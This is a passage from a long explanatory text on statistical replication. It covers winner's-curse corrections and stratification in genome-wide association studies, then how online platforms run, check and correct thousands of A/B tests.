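Reported replication rates vary a lot with the standard used. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis (2021), in *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals*, checked UK Biobank for 6,289 variants that had passed 5×10⁻⁸ in earlier studies of nine traits. The review *Bench Research Informed by GWAS Results* puts reproducibility in such a comparison at 85%. According to *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program*, known associations replicated at rates of 76% to 85% in several biobanks built on health records. But *Replication of Known and Identification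 of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets* reports that only 40% of earlier associations reach genome-wide significance again. A second study at 5×10⁻⁸ has to be very large to confirm a small effect, so the 40% rate reflects limited power more than false associations.

Palmer and Pe'er examined the replication stages that studies report in their own papers. They started with 332 papers on measurable traits such as height and cholesterol and could use 100. Of the 1,652 separate regions that these papers tried to replicate, 793 (48%) passed at 0.05. The effect sizes in the discovery samples implied that 1,498 (91%) should have passed.

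Much of that gap comes from the winner's curse, which is easiest to see in one variant. Suppose a study of 134,000 people estimates that a variant adds 1.5 millimetres of height per copy, with a standard error of 0.25 millimetres. The estimate is 6 standard errors from zero, slightly more than the 5.45 that 5×10⁻⁸ requires. The correction that Palmer and Pe'er use looks for the true effect β that would produce this estimate on average, counting only estimates that pass the threshold:

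observed effect = β + s × φ(β/s − c) / Φ(β/s − c)

Here s is the standard error, c is the threshold of 5.45, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The full formula also has terms for estimates that pass the threshold in the wrong direction, but they are negligible here. The solution is β = 1.14 millimetres, so about a quarter of the original estimate was due to luck.

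If the team tests the variant in 30,000 new people, the standard error is 0.53 millimetres. The variant would pass at 0.05 with 81% probability if its effect were 1.5 millimetres, as originally estimated, but with 58% probability if its effect were the corrected 1.14 millimetres. At 58%, about 42 of every hundred such variants would fail to replicate even though all of them are real. Reaching 80% power would take about 51,000 people, rather than the 29,000 calculated from the original estimate. For a variant that passed the original threshold by a wide margin, such as one at 10 standard errors, the correction is almost zero.

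Palmer and Pe'er applied this correction to every region, which reduced the expected number of replications from 1,498 to 888, still more than the 793 they observed. They traced the remaining gap to two problems. Many papers reported the maximum size of the replication sample instead of the number of people with data on each variant, which overstated their statistical power. Others used discovery and replication samples from different continents, where the correlations between neighbouring variants differ. In the 39 papers without either problem, the method predicted 458 replications among 707 regions, and there were 457.

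This is good evidence that most of the regions that failed to replicate were real effects tested in samples too small to confirm them. If a tenth of the 707 regions had been false, spread evenly, only about 416 would have replicated. But those 39 papers are 12% of the papers Palmer and Pe'er collected, and at least 58% of those they collected didn't report enough data to support their own replication claims. The study also covers only replications that a paper's own authors ran.

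Replicability has improved as samples have grown, according to *Considerations, Caveats, and Suggestions for the Use of Polygenic Scores*, which cites a 2018 review by Marigorta and colleagues. This is consistent with low power being a major cause of replication failures. In *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found that the winner's curse alone often can't explain these failures, and that differences in confounding between studies matter too.

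### When ancestry produces the association

The best-known confounder in genetics is population stratification, in which ancestry affects both a person's variants and, through environment or other genes, the trait.

Suppose a study recruits half of its people in the north of a continent and half in the south. Northerners are 2 centimetres taller on average because of their diet. A variant with no effect on height has a frequency of 60% in the north and 40% in the south. People with more copies are more likely to be northerners, so each copy appears to add about 3.8 millimetres. With 20,000 people the p-value is about 2×10⁻⁹. The association exists in the population, so recruiting more people will only make it more significant, and any other team that recruits from the same two regions will find it too. *Replication in genome wide association studies* warns that consistent replication may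 not eliminate false associations that come from biases many studies share.

The first defence is to study people of similar ancestry. The second is to adjust for ancestry, usually with principal components, the directions along which the genomes in a sample differ most. In the example, adjusting for a component that separates north from south would remove the false effect.

Researchers then need to know whether the adjustment worked. An early method, genomic control, uses the fact that most variants were assumed to have no effect on any given trait:

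1. For each variant, square the number of standard errors between its estimate and zero. This gives a χ² statistic.
2. Find the median χ² across the genome and divide it by 0.455, the median expected if no variant has any effect. The result is the inflation factor λ.
3. If λ is above 1, divide every χ² by λ and recalculate the p-values.

Genomic control fails for traits like height, which thousands of variants influence. Each real effect raises the χ² of neighbouring variants, so λ climbs well above 1 even without stratification. In *Genome-wide analysis in over 1 million individuals of European ancestry*, a study of blood pressure, λ was 1.82 for systolic pressure. Dividing each χ² by 1.82 would raise the significance threshold from 5.45 standard errors to about 7.4. Genomic control also applies the same correction to every variant, although stratification affects some much more than others.

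LD score regression tries to separate the two sources of inflation. (LD stands for linkage disequilibrium.) A variant's LD score is the sum of its squared correlations with all the variants in a window around it, including itself. A variant with squared correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with two neighbours, and none with the others, has a score of 1.8. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* describes the score as a variant's "friendliness". A variant with many friends is more likely to be correlated with one that affects the trait, so real effects should make χ² rise with the LD score. Stratification depends on how much a variant's frequency differs between populations, which the method assumes has nothing to do with its LD score. It should therefore raise χ² equally at every score:

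expected χ² = 1 + Na + (Nh²/M) × LD score

Researchers fit a line to χ² against LD score across the genome. Its slope, Nh²/M, reflects real effects, where N is the number of people, h² is the share of variation in the trait that common variants explain, and M is the number of variants. Its intercept, the value at a score of zero, is 1 + Na, where a is the contribution of confounding. An intercept above 1 therefore suggests confounding.

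In the blood pressure study, the intercept was 1.23 and the average χ² was about 3.55. Chance alone would give 1 for both, so the intercept's excess of 0.23 is about 9% of the total excess of 2.55. The study concludes that most of the inflation came from real effects. A sceptic could reply that a bias of that size might still matter a great deal to anyone who adds up thousands of variants.

### The natural selection that wasn't there

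Starting in 2012, several groups reported that genetic variants that make people taller are more common in northern Europe than in southern Europe. They used polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants, weighting each by its estimated effect. The gradient was too steep for random drift in variant frequencies to explain, so the groups concluded that natural selection had favoured height in the north. Another method, which estimates which variants have recently become more common in Britain, also suggested selection for height.

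Most of these studies took their effect sizes from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 height studies with about 253,000 people in total. The researchers knew that stratification could produce the same pattern, so they looked for replications. One group re-estimated the effects among siblings in the Framingham Heart Study, another used 6,307 Sardinians, and a third used about 17,500 pairs of siblings. All three supported the gradient. Sibling comparisons are supposed to be unaffected by stratification, because siblings have the same ancestry and inherit different variants from their parents at random.

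Two teams repeated the analysis with UK Biobank, whose participants have much more uniform ancestry. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) found that the north-south gradient disappeared. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019), by a team some of whom had worked on the original studies, found that it shrank dramatically. Both traced the error to GIANT's effect estimates, which tended to be larger than UK Biobank's for versions of a variant that were more common in Britain than in Tuscany. Each of the 79 GIANT studies had adjusted for ancestry separately, and Sohail and colleagues suggest that some were too small to do it well.

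The bias at each variant was tiny, but biases in the same direction add up. Suppose GIANT overestimated the effect of the version more common in the north by 0.1 millimetres at each of 1,700 variants, and the frequencies differed by 5 percentage points between north and south. The predicted height difference would be 1,700 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 17 millimetres. Random errors of 0.25 millimetres per variant would mostly cancel out, leaving an error of about 1 millimetre. The false gradient therefore grew when researchers included variants that fell far short of the 5×10⁻⁸ threshold.

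The replications had failed for different reasons. The Framingham and Sardinian analyses re-estimated effects in new people, but only for variants that GIANT had selected. If stratification makes versions common in the north more likely to be selected, the list is biased, and accurate estimates of their effects don't fix that. The analysis of 17,500 sibling pairs seemed the strongest check because it selected its own variants. But Berg and colleagues found signs of stratification there too, which a sibling study shouldn't have. In November 2018, the researchers who produced that dataset confirmed that a computational bug had left ancestry effects in their released data. The corrected data show no gradient.

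LD score regression had also seemed to support selection, because the relationship between height effects and recent changes in frequency grew stronger with LD score. The method assumes that stratification raises only the intercept. Berg and colleagues showed that this assumption was wrong here, because stratification can also raise the slope. When natural selection removes a harmful mutation, it also removes the neutral variants inherited with it. This happens more in regions of strong linkage disequilibrium, so frequencies drift faster there and populations differ more.

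The individual associations held up much better. GIANT and UK Biobank agreed closely on the effects of the leading variants, and Sohail and colleagues say their results don't cast doubt on GIANT's genome-wide significant findings. The threshold and replication had shown which variants are associated with height, but not that thousands of effect estimates were accurate enough to add up and compare between populations.

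### Comparing siblings

*Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger sibling comparison, with about 178,000 siblings from 19 cohorts. If one sibling has two copies of a variant and the other has one, the family average is 1.5, and the analysis tests whether the sibling who is half a copy above average also tends to be taller. Comparing siblings removes differences in ancestry and upbringing between families. The team selected its variants using UK Biobank participants outside the sibling sample, so the winner's curse couldn't account for any shrinkage.

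Genetic effects estimated within families were smaller than those from an ordinary analysis of the same people, by 10% for height, 22% for cognitive ability and 47% for educational attainment. For cholesterol and most other molecular traits, there was little difference. Stratification is only one possible cause of the shrinkage. Parents' genes can influence their children's education through the home they provide, even if the children don't inherit the relevant variants. People also tend to choose partners like themselves, which creates correlations between variants on different chromosomes. Howe and colleagues found that the shrinkage was fairly uniform across variants, which fits these two explanations better than stratification.

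The sibling data restored some evidence of selection on height. The correlation between variants' effects on height and recent changes in their frequency was 0.012 within families (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.020), compared with 0.022 in the ordinary analysis of the same people. Sohail and colleagues had measured 0.078 with GIANT's data. Noisier effect estimates weaken the correlation, so figures from different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but any selection was probably much weaker than researchers had thought.

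Family data also make the LD score intercept harder to interpret. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* reports intercepts above 1 for 29 traits in ordinary estimates and for 15 in family-based estimates, even though the latter should be free of stratification. Unrecognised relatives in the sample or a mismatched reference panel can also raise the intercept.

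Sibling studies have less power, because siblings often inherit the same variant and so add nothing to the comparison. Howe and colleagues still recommend large samples of unrelated people for discovering variants, and family data for traits such as education. The two designs can lead to different conclusions. In the ordinary analysis, the genetic effects on education and on body mass index had a correlation of −0.32, which suggests that many variants influence both. Within families it was −0.05, with a confidence interval that included zero. A second sample of unrelated people from the same population would probably have replicated the −0.32, because it would have had the same patterns of upbringing and partner choice.

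## How do online platforms run thousands of A/B tests at once?

An A/B test randomly assigns each visitor to a version, so ancestry and diet can't bias it the way they bias a genetic study. Both groups end up with about the same mix of people, even in traits nobody has measured. A web company can also make a new random split whenever it likes, at almost no cost. Microsoft was running more than 10,000 A/B tests a year in 2018 (Gupta, Ulanova and colleagues, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Experimentation Platform*). It now runs about 100,000 a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026).

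### Putting one user in many tests

Platforms put each user in many tests at the same time. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was already running more than 250 tests on a typical day in 2013. If those tests had needed separate users, each would have had 0.4% of Bing's users, and the smallest effect it could detect would have been about 16 times larger (the square root of 250) than in a test on all users.

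They do this with a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a piece of text into a number. The number looks random, but the same text always produces the same number. For the sign-up button test, the platform would:

1. join the visitor's ID to the name of the test, for example "48213-button";
2. hash the result and keep the last three digits, a number from 0 to 999;
3. show the old page if the number is below 500, and the new page otherwise.

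A visitor sees the same page on every visit, and the company doesn't need to store a list of who is in which group. If another team tests a banner on the same page, it hashes "48213-banner" and gets an unrelated number. About half of the people with the larger button see the banner, as do about half of those with the old button. If the banner raises sign-ups by 1 percentage point, both button groups gain about half a point and the gap between them stays the same.

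Some tests can't safely run on the same user. If one team tests red text in adverts while another tests a red background, anyone who gets both can't read the advert. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang et al., 2010) describes Google's solution, which sorts the settings that control a page into layers. Text colour and background colour would go in the same layer, and the formula that ranks search results in a different one. Each test may change settings in only one layer, and tests within a layer divide the users between them, so a user can be in several tests at once but only one per layer. Different layers use different hashes, so a user's group in one layer has no connection with their group in another.

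### Do the tests interfere with each other?

Two tests interact when the effect of one depends on which version the user sees in the other. Suppose the larger button adds 1.2 points without the banner but only 0.4 points with it. If both tests run at once, the button test will measure the average, 0.8 points, which is wrong whether or not the company keeps the banner.

Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* (2023) reports a search for interactions, where one test changes the effect of another, in four products that each run hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. The tests in these products all overlap, so nobody had separated the pairs likely to interact beforehand. For one day per product, the analysts took every pair of tests and every metric, and compared one test's effect among users in the other test's control group with its effect among users in the treatment group. This produced hundreds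 of thousands of p-values. Without interactions, 5% of them should fall below 0.05 and 0.1% below 0.001, and all four products came very close to this pattern. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flagged no interactions in three products and 1 in 50,000 combinations of test pair and metric in the fourth. None of the flagged combinations had two statistically significant effects in opposite directions.

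Microsoft concedes that the analysis could have missed small interactions, such as an effect of 10% in one group and 11% in the other. It could have missed larger ones too. Each of the two effects is estimated from only half the users, so the standard error of the difference between them is twice that of an ordinary test. After a correction for 200,000 comparisons, an interaction would have to be about four times as large as the smallest effect an ordinary test can reliably detect in order to be detected just as reliably. A few moderate interactions could therefore have gone unnoticed, but if they were common, the p-values would have departed from the expected pattern. For a company that mainly needs to know whether to launch a change, this is good evidence that overlapping tests are safe.

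Vista's *Detecting interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023) describes two dashboards the company built for staff without statistical training. One lists pairs of tests that share traffic, since only those can interact, and the other checks those pairs for an interaction.

### Why don't platforms correct across tests?

A company that runs 100,000 A/B tests a year usually judges each one at a significance threshold of 0.05, regardless of what other teams are testing, whereas a geneticist who tests a million variants divides the threshold by a million.

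The main argument for controlling errors within each test is that the tests don't lead to a joint conclusion. A genome-wide scan produces one list of findings for one disease, and a false entry spoils the list. Tests of a search ranking formula and a sign-up button have different owners, who make separate decisions. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) defends Spotify's use of within-test control on these grounds. A false positive leads one team to launch one feature that does nothing, so the company needs to limit the risk in each decision. The random splits are also independent, so an unlucky split in one test doesn't affect the others, whereas all the results of a genetic study come from the same people.

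Correcting across tests would also require many more users per test. If Microsoft treated a year's 100,000 tests as one family, Bonferroni's threshold would be 5×10⁻⁷, and each test would need about 4.4 times as many users for the same power. If new users arrived at a steady rate, a two-week test would take about nine weeks. A team's threshold would also depend on how many unrelated tests its colleagues ran that year. The number of tests doesn't change the share of wins that are false, as the false positive risk formula shows.

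Critics reply that errors still add up across tests. *Always Valid Inference*, a 2015 paper whose methods a commercial platform adopted, warns that false positives over successive tests "may compound dramatically". *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) treats the share of discoveries that are false as the share of a company's implementation budget that is wasted. In its simulations, up to half of discoveries are false when 80% of changes have no effect and there is no correction for multiple testing. A share that high requires power of 20% or less, so larger tests would solve much of the problem.

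Schultzberg also rejects the FDR as a target, because most product changes do nothing and a lenient rule would let too many of them through. That is a reasonable argument for preferring Bonferroni to Benjamini-Hochberg for the metrics inside one test, but not for leaving results uncorrected across tests, as companies do now. Benjamini-Hochberg with a 5% target never accepts a p-value above 0.05, so it would be stricter than current practice.

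On balance, judging tests separately makes sense when the decisions are separate. It makes less sense when one team tries ten useless versions of an idea in ten tests and launches the best, because the chance of at least one false win is then 22%. It also fails when someone searches the pooled results for the most striking ones. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022) describes a system that scans every test, metric and pair of versions for changes in inequality between groups of users, and alerts the owners of the tests it flags. It applies a Bonferroni correction across the whole scan, because owners would soon ignore it if it raised many false alarms. Microsoft's search for interactions needed a correction for the same reason.

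### What counts as a win?

One test can also produce many p-values. At Microsoft, a single test can generate hundreds or even thousands of metrics, so a team that looks through them all will nearly always find something significant. The standard defence is to choose one main criterion before the test starts, often called the overall evaluation criterion, which can be a single metric or a weighted combination of several. Because the team judges the result on that criterion alone, it doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons.

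The other metrics still matter, because a change can have side effects. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), a standard textbook, Kohavi, Tang and Xu suggest sorting them by how likely the change was to move them, and using a stricter threshold for the less likely ones:

| Metrics that the change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| should move | 0.05 |
| might move indirectly | 0.01 |
| is unlikely to move | 0.001 |

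This is the prior-odds argument from genetics. At 80% power, a significant result multiplies the odds of a real effect by 16 at a threshold of 0.05, by 80 at 0.01 and by 800 at 0.001. If the prior odds were 1 to 2 for the first group, 1 to 10 for the second and 1 to 100 for the third, a significant result in any group would raise them to 8 to 1.

A single criterion takes long research and wide agreement within a company, and a large company with several lines of business may need more than one. That is the view of Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, who set out the rule that Spotify uses instead. It sorts metrics into four types, and recommends launching a change only if all four conditions hold:

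| Type | Example | Condition for launch | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | minutes of music played | at least one is significantly better | divide the threshold by the number of success metrics |
| Guardrail | minutes of podcasts played | every one passes a test that any loss is smaller than a set margin | none to the threshold, but each test needs more power |
| Deterioration | share of users with a crash, plus all the metrics above | none is significantly worse | divide a separate threshold by the number of deterioration and quality tests |
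| Quality | balance of users between the groups | no check fails | as for deterioration |

A guardrail metric is one that a change must not worsen, even if the change improves the success metrics. In the example, it shows whether people are playing more music only because they are playing fewer podcasts.

The corrections depend on how many chances a bad change has to be launched. A useless change can win on any success metric, so the threshold has to be stricter when there are more of them. Guardrails don't require a stricter threshold, because a change must pass them all. If a change truly damages podcast listening by more than the margin, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that guardrail, and adding more guardrails can only lower its chance of launch. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, the threshold for each success metric is therefore 0.025, whereas correcting for all twelve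 would make it about 0.004. Schultzberg also calls a launch correct whenever the change truly improves a success metric, even if it passed a guardrail by mistake. That definition would defeat the purpose of guardrails, but the 5% limit doesn't depend on it.

Guardrails do reduce a test's power. Suppose a change is harmless and each guardrail test has an 80% chance of confirming it. With ten independent guardrails, the chance that all ten confirm it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To prevent this, Spotify divides the permitted chance of a miss, usually 20%, by the number of guardrails plus one. Each of the ten tests then needs about 98% power, which takes more than twice as many users. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated tests with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, in which the change truly helped and did no harm. The rule approved the change 26% of the time without any correction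 and 86% of the time with their corrections. When the metrics are strongly correlated, the corrections lead to more users than the test needs, and power rises to about 95%.

Spotify uses the Bonferroni correction for its success metrics, although Schultzberg analysed 1,296 Spotify tests and found that more powerful ways of controlling the family-wise error rate would have raised the share of launches by 4 to 5 percentage points. Bonferroni gives every metric a confidence interval that agrees with its test, and it fits into the ordinary sample-size formula. With two success metrics, a test needs about 20% more users than with one.

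Commercial platforms correct for multiple testing in different ways. Spotify's *Experimentation RFP*, updated in May 2026, compares nine platforms, including the one Spotify sells. Eight offer some correction within a test, and PostHog offers none. GrowthBook, like Spotify, leaves guardrail metrics out of the correction. Optimizely uses a tiered version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, so that adding secondary metrics doesn't make it harder to detect a change in the main one.

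### Looking for harm, and showing that harm is small

Platforms can test a guardrail metric in two ways. A harm test, which statisticians call an inferiority test, blocks a change only if the data show that it made the metric worse. A non-inferiority test blocks a change unless the data show that any loss is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

Suppose 5% of visitors to the sign-up page later buy something, and the larger button lowers that to 4.7% by attracting people in too much of a hurry to read the prices. Purchases would fall by 6%. With 10,000 visitors to each version of the page, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, as large as the drop itself. A harm test at 0.05 would miss the drop 74% of the time, and the team might take "no significant harm" as reassurance.

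If the company instead used a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.2 points, the button would pass only if the lower limit of its confidence interval were above −0.2 points. The measured purchase rate would have to rise by about 0.3 points. A button that really lowers the rate by 0.3 points would pass about 2% of the time.

However, a harmless button would pass only 16% of the time, because 10,000 visitors are too few to rule out a loss of 0.2 points. Raising its chance of passing to 80% would take about 147,000 visitors per page. Unlike a harm test, which gets easier to pass as the sample shrinks, a non-inferiority test gets harder, so a team can't use a small test to get a change past a non-inferiority guardrail.

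Spotify uses both harm tests and non-inferiority tests because the non-inferiority margin may be too generous. With a million visitors per page, a real drop of 0.1 points would usually pass the non-inferiority test with the 0.2-point margin, but the harm test would usually find it significant, and Spotify's rule would then block the launch. Harm tests also need no margin, so the company can apply them to its most important metrics in every A/B test without teams configuring anything. In *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, Schultzberg writes that new teams at Spotify commonly start with harm tests, and that within a year almost all of them use non-inferiority tests for their guardrails. Guardrails trigger rollbacks in 42% of Spotify's tests.

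Neither kind of test limits the total damage from many launches. If each of ten changes cuts purchases by 1% and each passes a test with a 1% margin, the company loses nearly 10% of its purchases. Spotify warns that small regressions compound like this in metrics that nobody is watching. The losses build up because the company judges each test separately, and a stricter threshold for success metrics does not reduce them.

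### Checking the test itself

All these calculations assume that the platform splits users at random, records what they do and computes the p-values correctly. Companies check these assumptions directly.

An A/A test shows both groups the same page. Any significant difference is a false positive, so about 5% of A/A tests should be significant at the 0.05 level. A company that runs 1,000 should expect between about 36 and 64 significant results. Many more would suggest that the formula for the standard error is wrong. A common cause is assigning users at random but analysing their visits as if they were independent. One person's visits resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent visits. If the true variance is 1.5 times the calculated one, about 11% of A/A tests will be significant, more than double the stated rate. Companies can easily run many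 A/A tests by repeatedly splitting past data at random, much as geneticists shuffle the labels of patients and controls.

Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a change that should have had no effect on users but appeared to harm them, with a p-value of 0.01. A platform can also check such a result with a retrospective A/A analysis, which compares the two groups on data from before the test began. If they already differed then, the change probably didn't cause the difference seen in the test.

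The sample ratio mismatch check tests whether the groups in an experiment have the sizes they were meant to have. In a study of online adverts that Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues criticise, the design called for an even split between adverts with rounded and sharp corners, but the rounded ones received 65,495 impressions and the sharp ones 83,331. Each group should have had about 74,413, with a standard deviation of 193. The actual counts were 46 standard deviations away from that, and the probability of such a gap by chance is about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰. Google's advertising system sends adverts to the people most likely to click on them instead of assigning people at random, so the two groups were different kinds of people and the comparison couldn't show the effect of the corners.

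Even a small mismatch in group sizes can invalidate a test. Suppose a new sign-up page doesn't change whether anyone signs up, but it crashes on some old phones before the visit is recorded. The company assigns 100,000 visitors to each page and records only 97,000 on the new one. If none of the missing 3,000 would have signed up, each page has 10,000 sign-ups, and the new page appears to have a rate of 10.3% against 10%. The p-value is 0.02, so the test wrongly favors the new page. The sample ratio check gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹, which reveals the problem.

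Platforms usually discard a result that fails the check, however good it looks. InfoQ (2025) reports that Spotify counts a test as successful only if it is valid, with a healthy traffic split, and supports a clear decision. The check needs a strict threshold, because at 0.05 a platform running 100,000 sound tests a year would discard about 5,000 of them.

An implausibly large effect can be the first sign of a bug in a test. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tested a donation box with round corners instead of square ones and measured a 15% fall in donations. Its staff doubted that the effect could be so large and asked an outside statistician, who noticed that the groups were unbalanced. According to *Power Analysis is Essential*, a bug had made the new version's share of the data vary between 50% and 100% during the test instead of staying at 50%.

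## How many winning A/B tests are false, and how do platforms check?

An A/B test can pass every platform check and still produce a false win. How often this happens depends heavily on the company's success rate, which the company can estimate if it has thousands of past results.

In their 2022 paper, Kohavi and colleagues collected published success rates and calculated the false positive risk that each implies at a threshold of 0.05:

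| Source | Success rate | Risk at 80% power | Risk at 50% power | Risk at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% | 37% | 59% |
| Netflix, Google Ads and Booking.com | 10% | 22% | 31% | 53% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% | 22% | 41% |
| Avinash Kaushik, a web analytics author | 20% | 11% | 17% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

These are ballpark figures, because organisations count successes differently and nobody knows the true rates. What a company observes is its win rate, the share of tests that end in a significant improvement. The win rate includes some false wins and leaves out real improvements that the tests missed. In a comment on the paper, Kohavi gives a correction for both:

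share of ideas that don't work = (power − win rate) / (power − α)

Here α, the chance that a useless change wins, is 0.025. With a win rate of 10%, the success rate is 9.7% if the power is 80% and 15.8% if it is 50%. The false positive risk changes much less, from 23% to 21%. Useless changes produce at most about 25 wins in 1,000 tests, and this company has 100 wins, so at most about a quarter of them are false, whatever its power. This limit assumes that the tests work properly and that nobody reworks a failed idea until it wins.

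Microsoft's platform uses past tests to estimate the probability that each effect is real, and shows experimenters this estimate alongside the result.

### False discoveries among Optimizely's customers

Smaller companies usually rent testing software from a vendor. Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on one such platform. According to the marketing newsletter MarketerHire, the data came from Optimizely and date from 2014.

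Nobody can tell whether a single significant result came from a change that does nothing, but the p-values of many tests together give a good idea of what fraction did. If a change does nothing, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it has a real effect, its p-value will probably be close to 0. Nearly all the p-values above 0.5 therefore come from changes that do nothing, and about as many such changes must have p-values below 0.5.

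Suppose 350 of 1,000 tests have p-values above 0.5. Then about 700 of the changes do nothing, and 35 of those should be significant at 0.05 by chance. If 170 tests are significant in total, about 21% of them are false positives. Penn State's *Estimating m0 (or π0)* describes this as Storey's method, which geneticists use on genome-wide data.

Berman and Van den Bulte estimated the false discovery rate with three methods. The estimates ranged from 18% to 25% for results significant at 0.05, and from 28% to 37% at 0.10. About 70% of the changes had no effect. Berman and Van den Bulte advise managers to expect that one in five changes with a significant result at the 0.05 level will have no effect after launch.

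They attribute these rates mostly to the large share of changes with no effect rather than to low power, but power seems to have mattered too. If 70% of changes have no effect and 20% of significant results are false, the average power must be about 47%. Raising it to 80% would cut the share of false results to about 13%.

The data are old, and Optimizely (2015) replaced its statistical methods soon after the tests ran. It said the new methods could cut the chance of wrongly declaring a winner or loser from 30% to 5%. The old methods were valid only if customers fixed the sample size in advance and didn't stop when a result looked good. We therefore can't use the range of 18% to 25% to estimate how many of Optimizely's wins are false today. The 70% figure should be less outdated, because it depends more on the quality of customers' ideas than on the software.

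Even that figure may not hold for other companies. *A meta-analytic investigation of 𝑝-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020) covers 2,482 experiments that 245 online retailers ran on a third-party platform between 2014 and 2017. It reports little or no sign that the retailers stopped tests when they reached significance. The average p-value was 0.427. Doubling that average, a crude version of the histogram method, suggests that up to 85% of the changes had no effect.

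Many of those changes may have had effects too small to detect. A test with the dataset's median traffic (about 37,800 sessions) and median conversion rate (4.3%) has 80% power to detect only improvements of about 14% or more, while most real improvements are under 1%.

### The rounded corners

The online advert study that failed the sample ratio check came from a 2023 paper by Biswas, Abell and Chacko, who argued that rounded shapes get more clicks than sharp ones. The paper also included a properly randomised test on a start-up's website, in which 32 of 445 visits led to a click with square corners and 53 of 474 with rounded corners. That is a lift (relative improvement) of 55%, with a p-value of 0.037.

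Kohavi and colleagues doubted it because lifts rarely exceeded 2% or 3% in the thousands of tests they had reviewed. They ran the comparison at the SeaWorld theme park in Orlando and at two Norwegian online shops, Obs and Obs-BYGG, and published the results in March 2026.

| Test | Sample | Lift from rounded corners | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 919 visits | 55% | 0.037 |
| SeaWorld | 2.9 million users | 0.16% | 0.20 |
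| Obs-BYGG | 2.25 million users | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs | 1.95 million users | 0.73% | 0.09 |

The three replications together give a lift of 0.21%, with a p-value of 0.08. Detecting a lift of 2% on the original site with 80% power would have taken about 516,000 users per version, so a test with 919 visits had about 3% power. On average, a significant result from such a test exaggerates a true lift of 2% by a factor of about 28, and a true lift of 0.21% by a factor of more than 200.

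The replications weren't exact. The original website no longer exists, and the new tests counted clicks on different buttons in different markets. The Norwegian shops already had round buttons and tested square ones. Rounded corners may well matter more on some sites than on others, but that is unlikely to explain a 260-fold difference. The replications also leave open whether rounded corners have any effect, because even the SeaWorld test had only 39% power to detect a lift of 0.21%. Few companies could ever detect an effect that small, so most have little reason to care about it.

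The project has since tested other popular design ideas. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues, 2026) reports eight replications of four patterns: rounded buttons, faster pages, the coupon-code field and a "sticky" call-to-action button. The median test had 2.4 million users. All eight estimates were substantially smaller than the published claims. Only two were significant in the expected direction, and one in the opposite direction. Even these tests were too small to measure effects on purchases or revenue, so the team used measures such as clicks and items added to a cart.

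The winner's curse is much stronger in these results than in a large company's archive, because people publish and share the most striking results, often from small tests. Most of the company's wins may therefore be less exaggerated.

### Stricter thresholds and repeat runs

Repeating only the tests with uncertain results takes fewer users than making every test large enough to meet a stricter threshold. Airbnb's search team used a threshold of 0.01 and reran any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10.

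The gain from this rule is easy to estimate. Suppose 8% of ideas work, each test has 80% power at 0.05, and a rerun of the same size has to be significant at 0.05:

| Launch rule | Real improvements launched | Share of launches that are false |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 80% | 26% |
| p below 0.01 | 59% | 9% |
| p below 0.01, or between 0.01 and 0.10 with a successful rerun | 82% | 8% |

About 6% of tests need a rerun, so traffic rises by about 6%. In return, the company launches slightly more real improvements and less than a third as many false ones. A rerun also gives a new estimate of the effect that is not biased by the luck that got the change selected.

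Experimenters can also plan, before a test begins, to extend it if the result is borderline instead of starting again. At the scheduled end, they launch the clear winners, drop the changes that show no promise, and let the borderline tests collect more users. The final analysis includes all the data, so, like joint analysis in genetics, it has more power than a separate rerun but needs stricter thresholds and still overestimates the effect.

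Berman and Van den Bulte recommend another two-stage design, in which the company first tries several versions of a change and then tests the most promising. This helps when most ideas do nothing, because trying more versions makes it more likely that at least one is good.

Very large effects deserve suspicion even when the p-value is low. GuessTheTest, a website that shares A/B tests, published one in which a new landing page raised conversions by 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. The old page converted 3 of 82 visitors and the new one 12 of 75. Kohavi and colleagues had worked on tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft and had never seen an improvement anywhere near that size. They calculated that the test had about 3% power to detect a 10% lift. Even if a third of such ideas work, a significant result at that power has a 63% chance of being false. To reduce that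 risk to 5%, the p-value would have to be below 0.0016. GuessTheTest later added a note that the test was underpowered and suggested repeating it.

### Do the reported wins add up?

Companies often add up the estimated effects of their launches to show what the testing programme achieved. The winner's curse tends to inflate the estimate for each launched change, so the total is usually too high. In *Winner's Curse*, Lee and Shen (2018) studied how to estimate the bias in the total.

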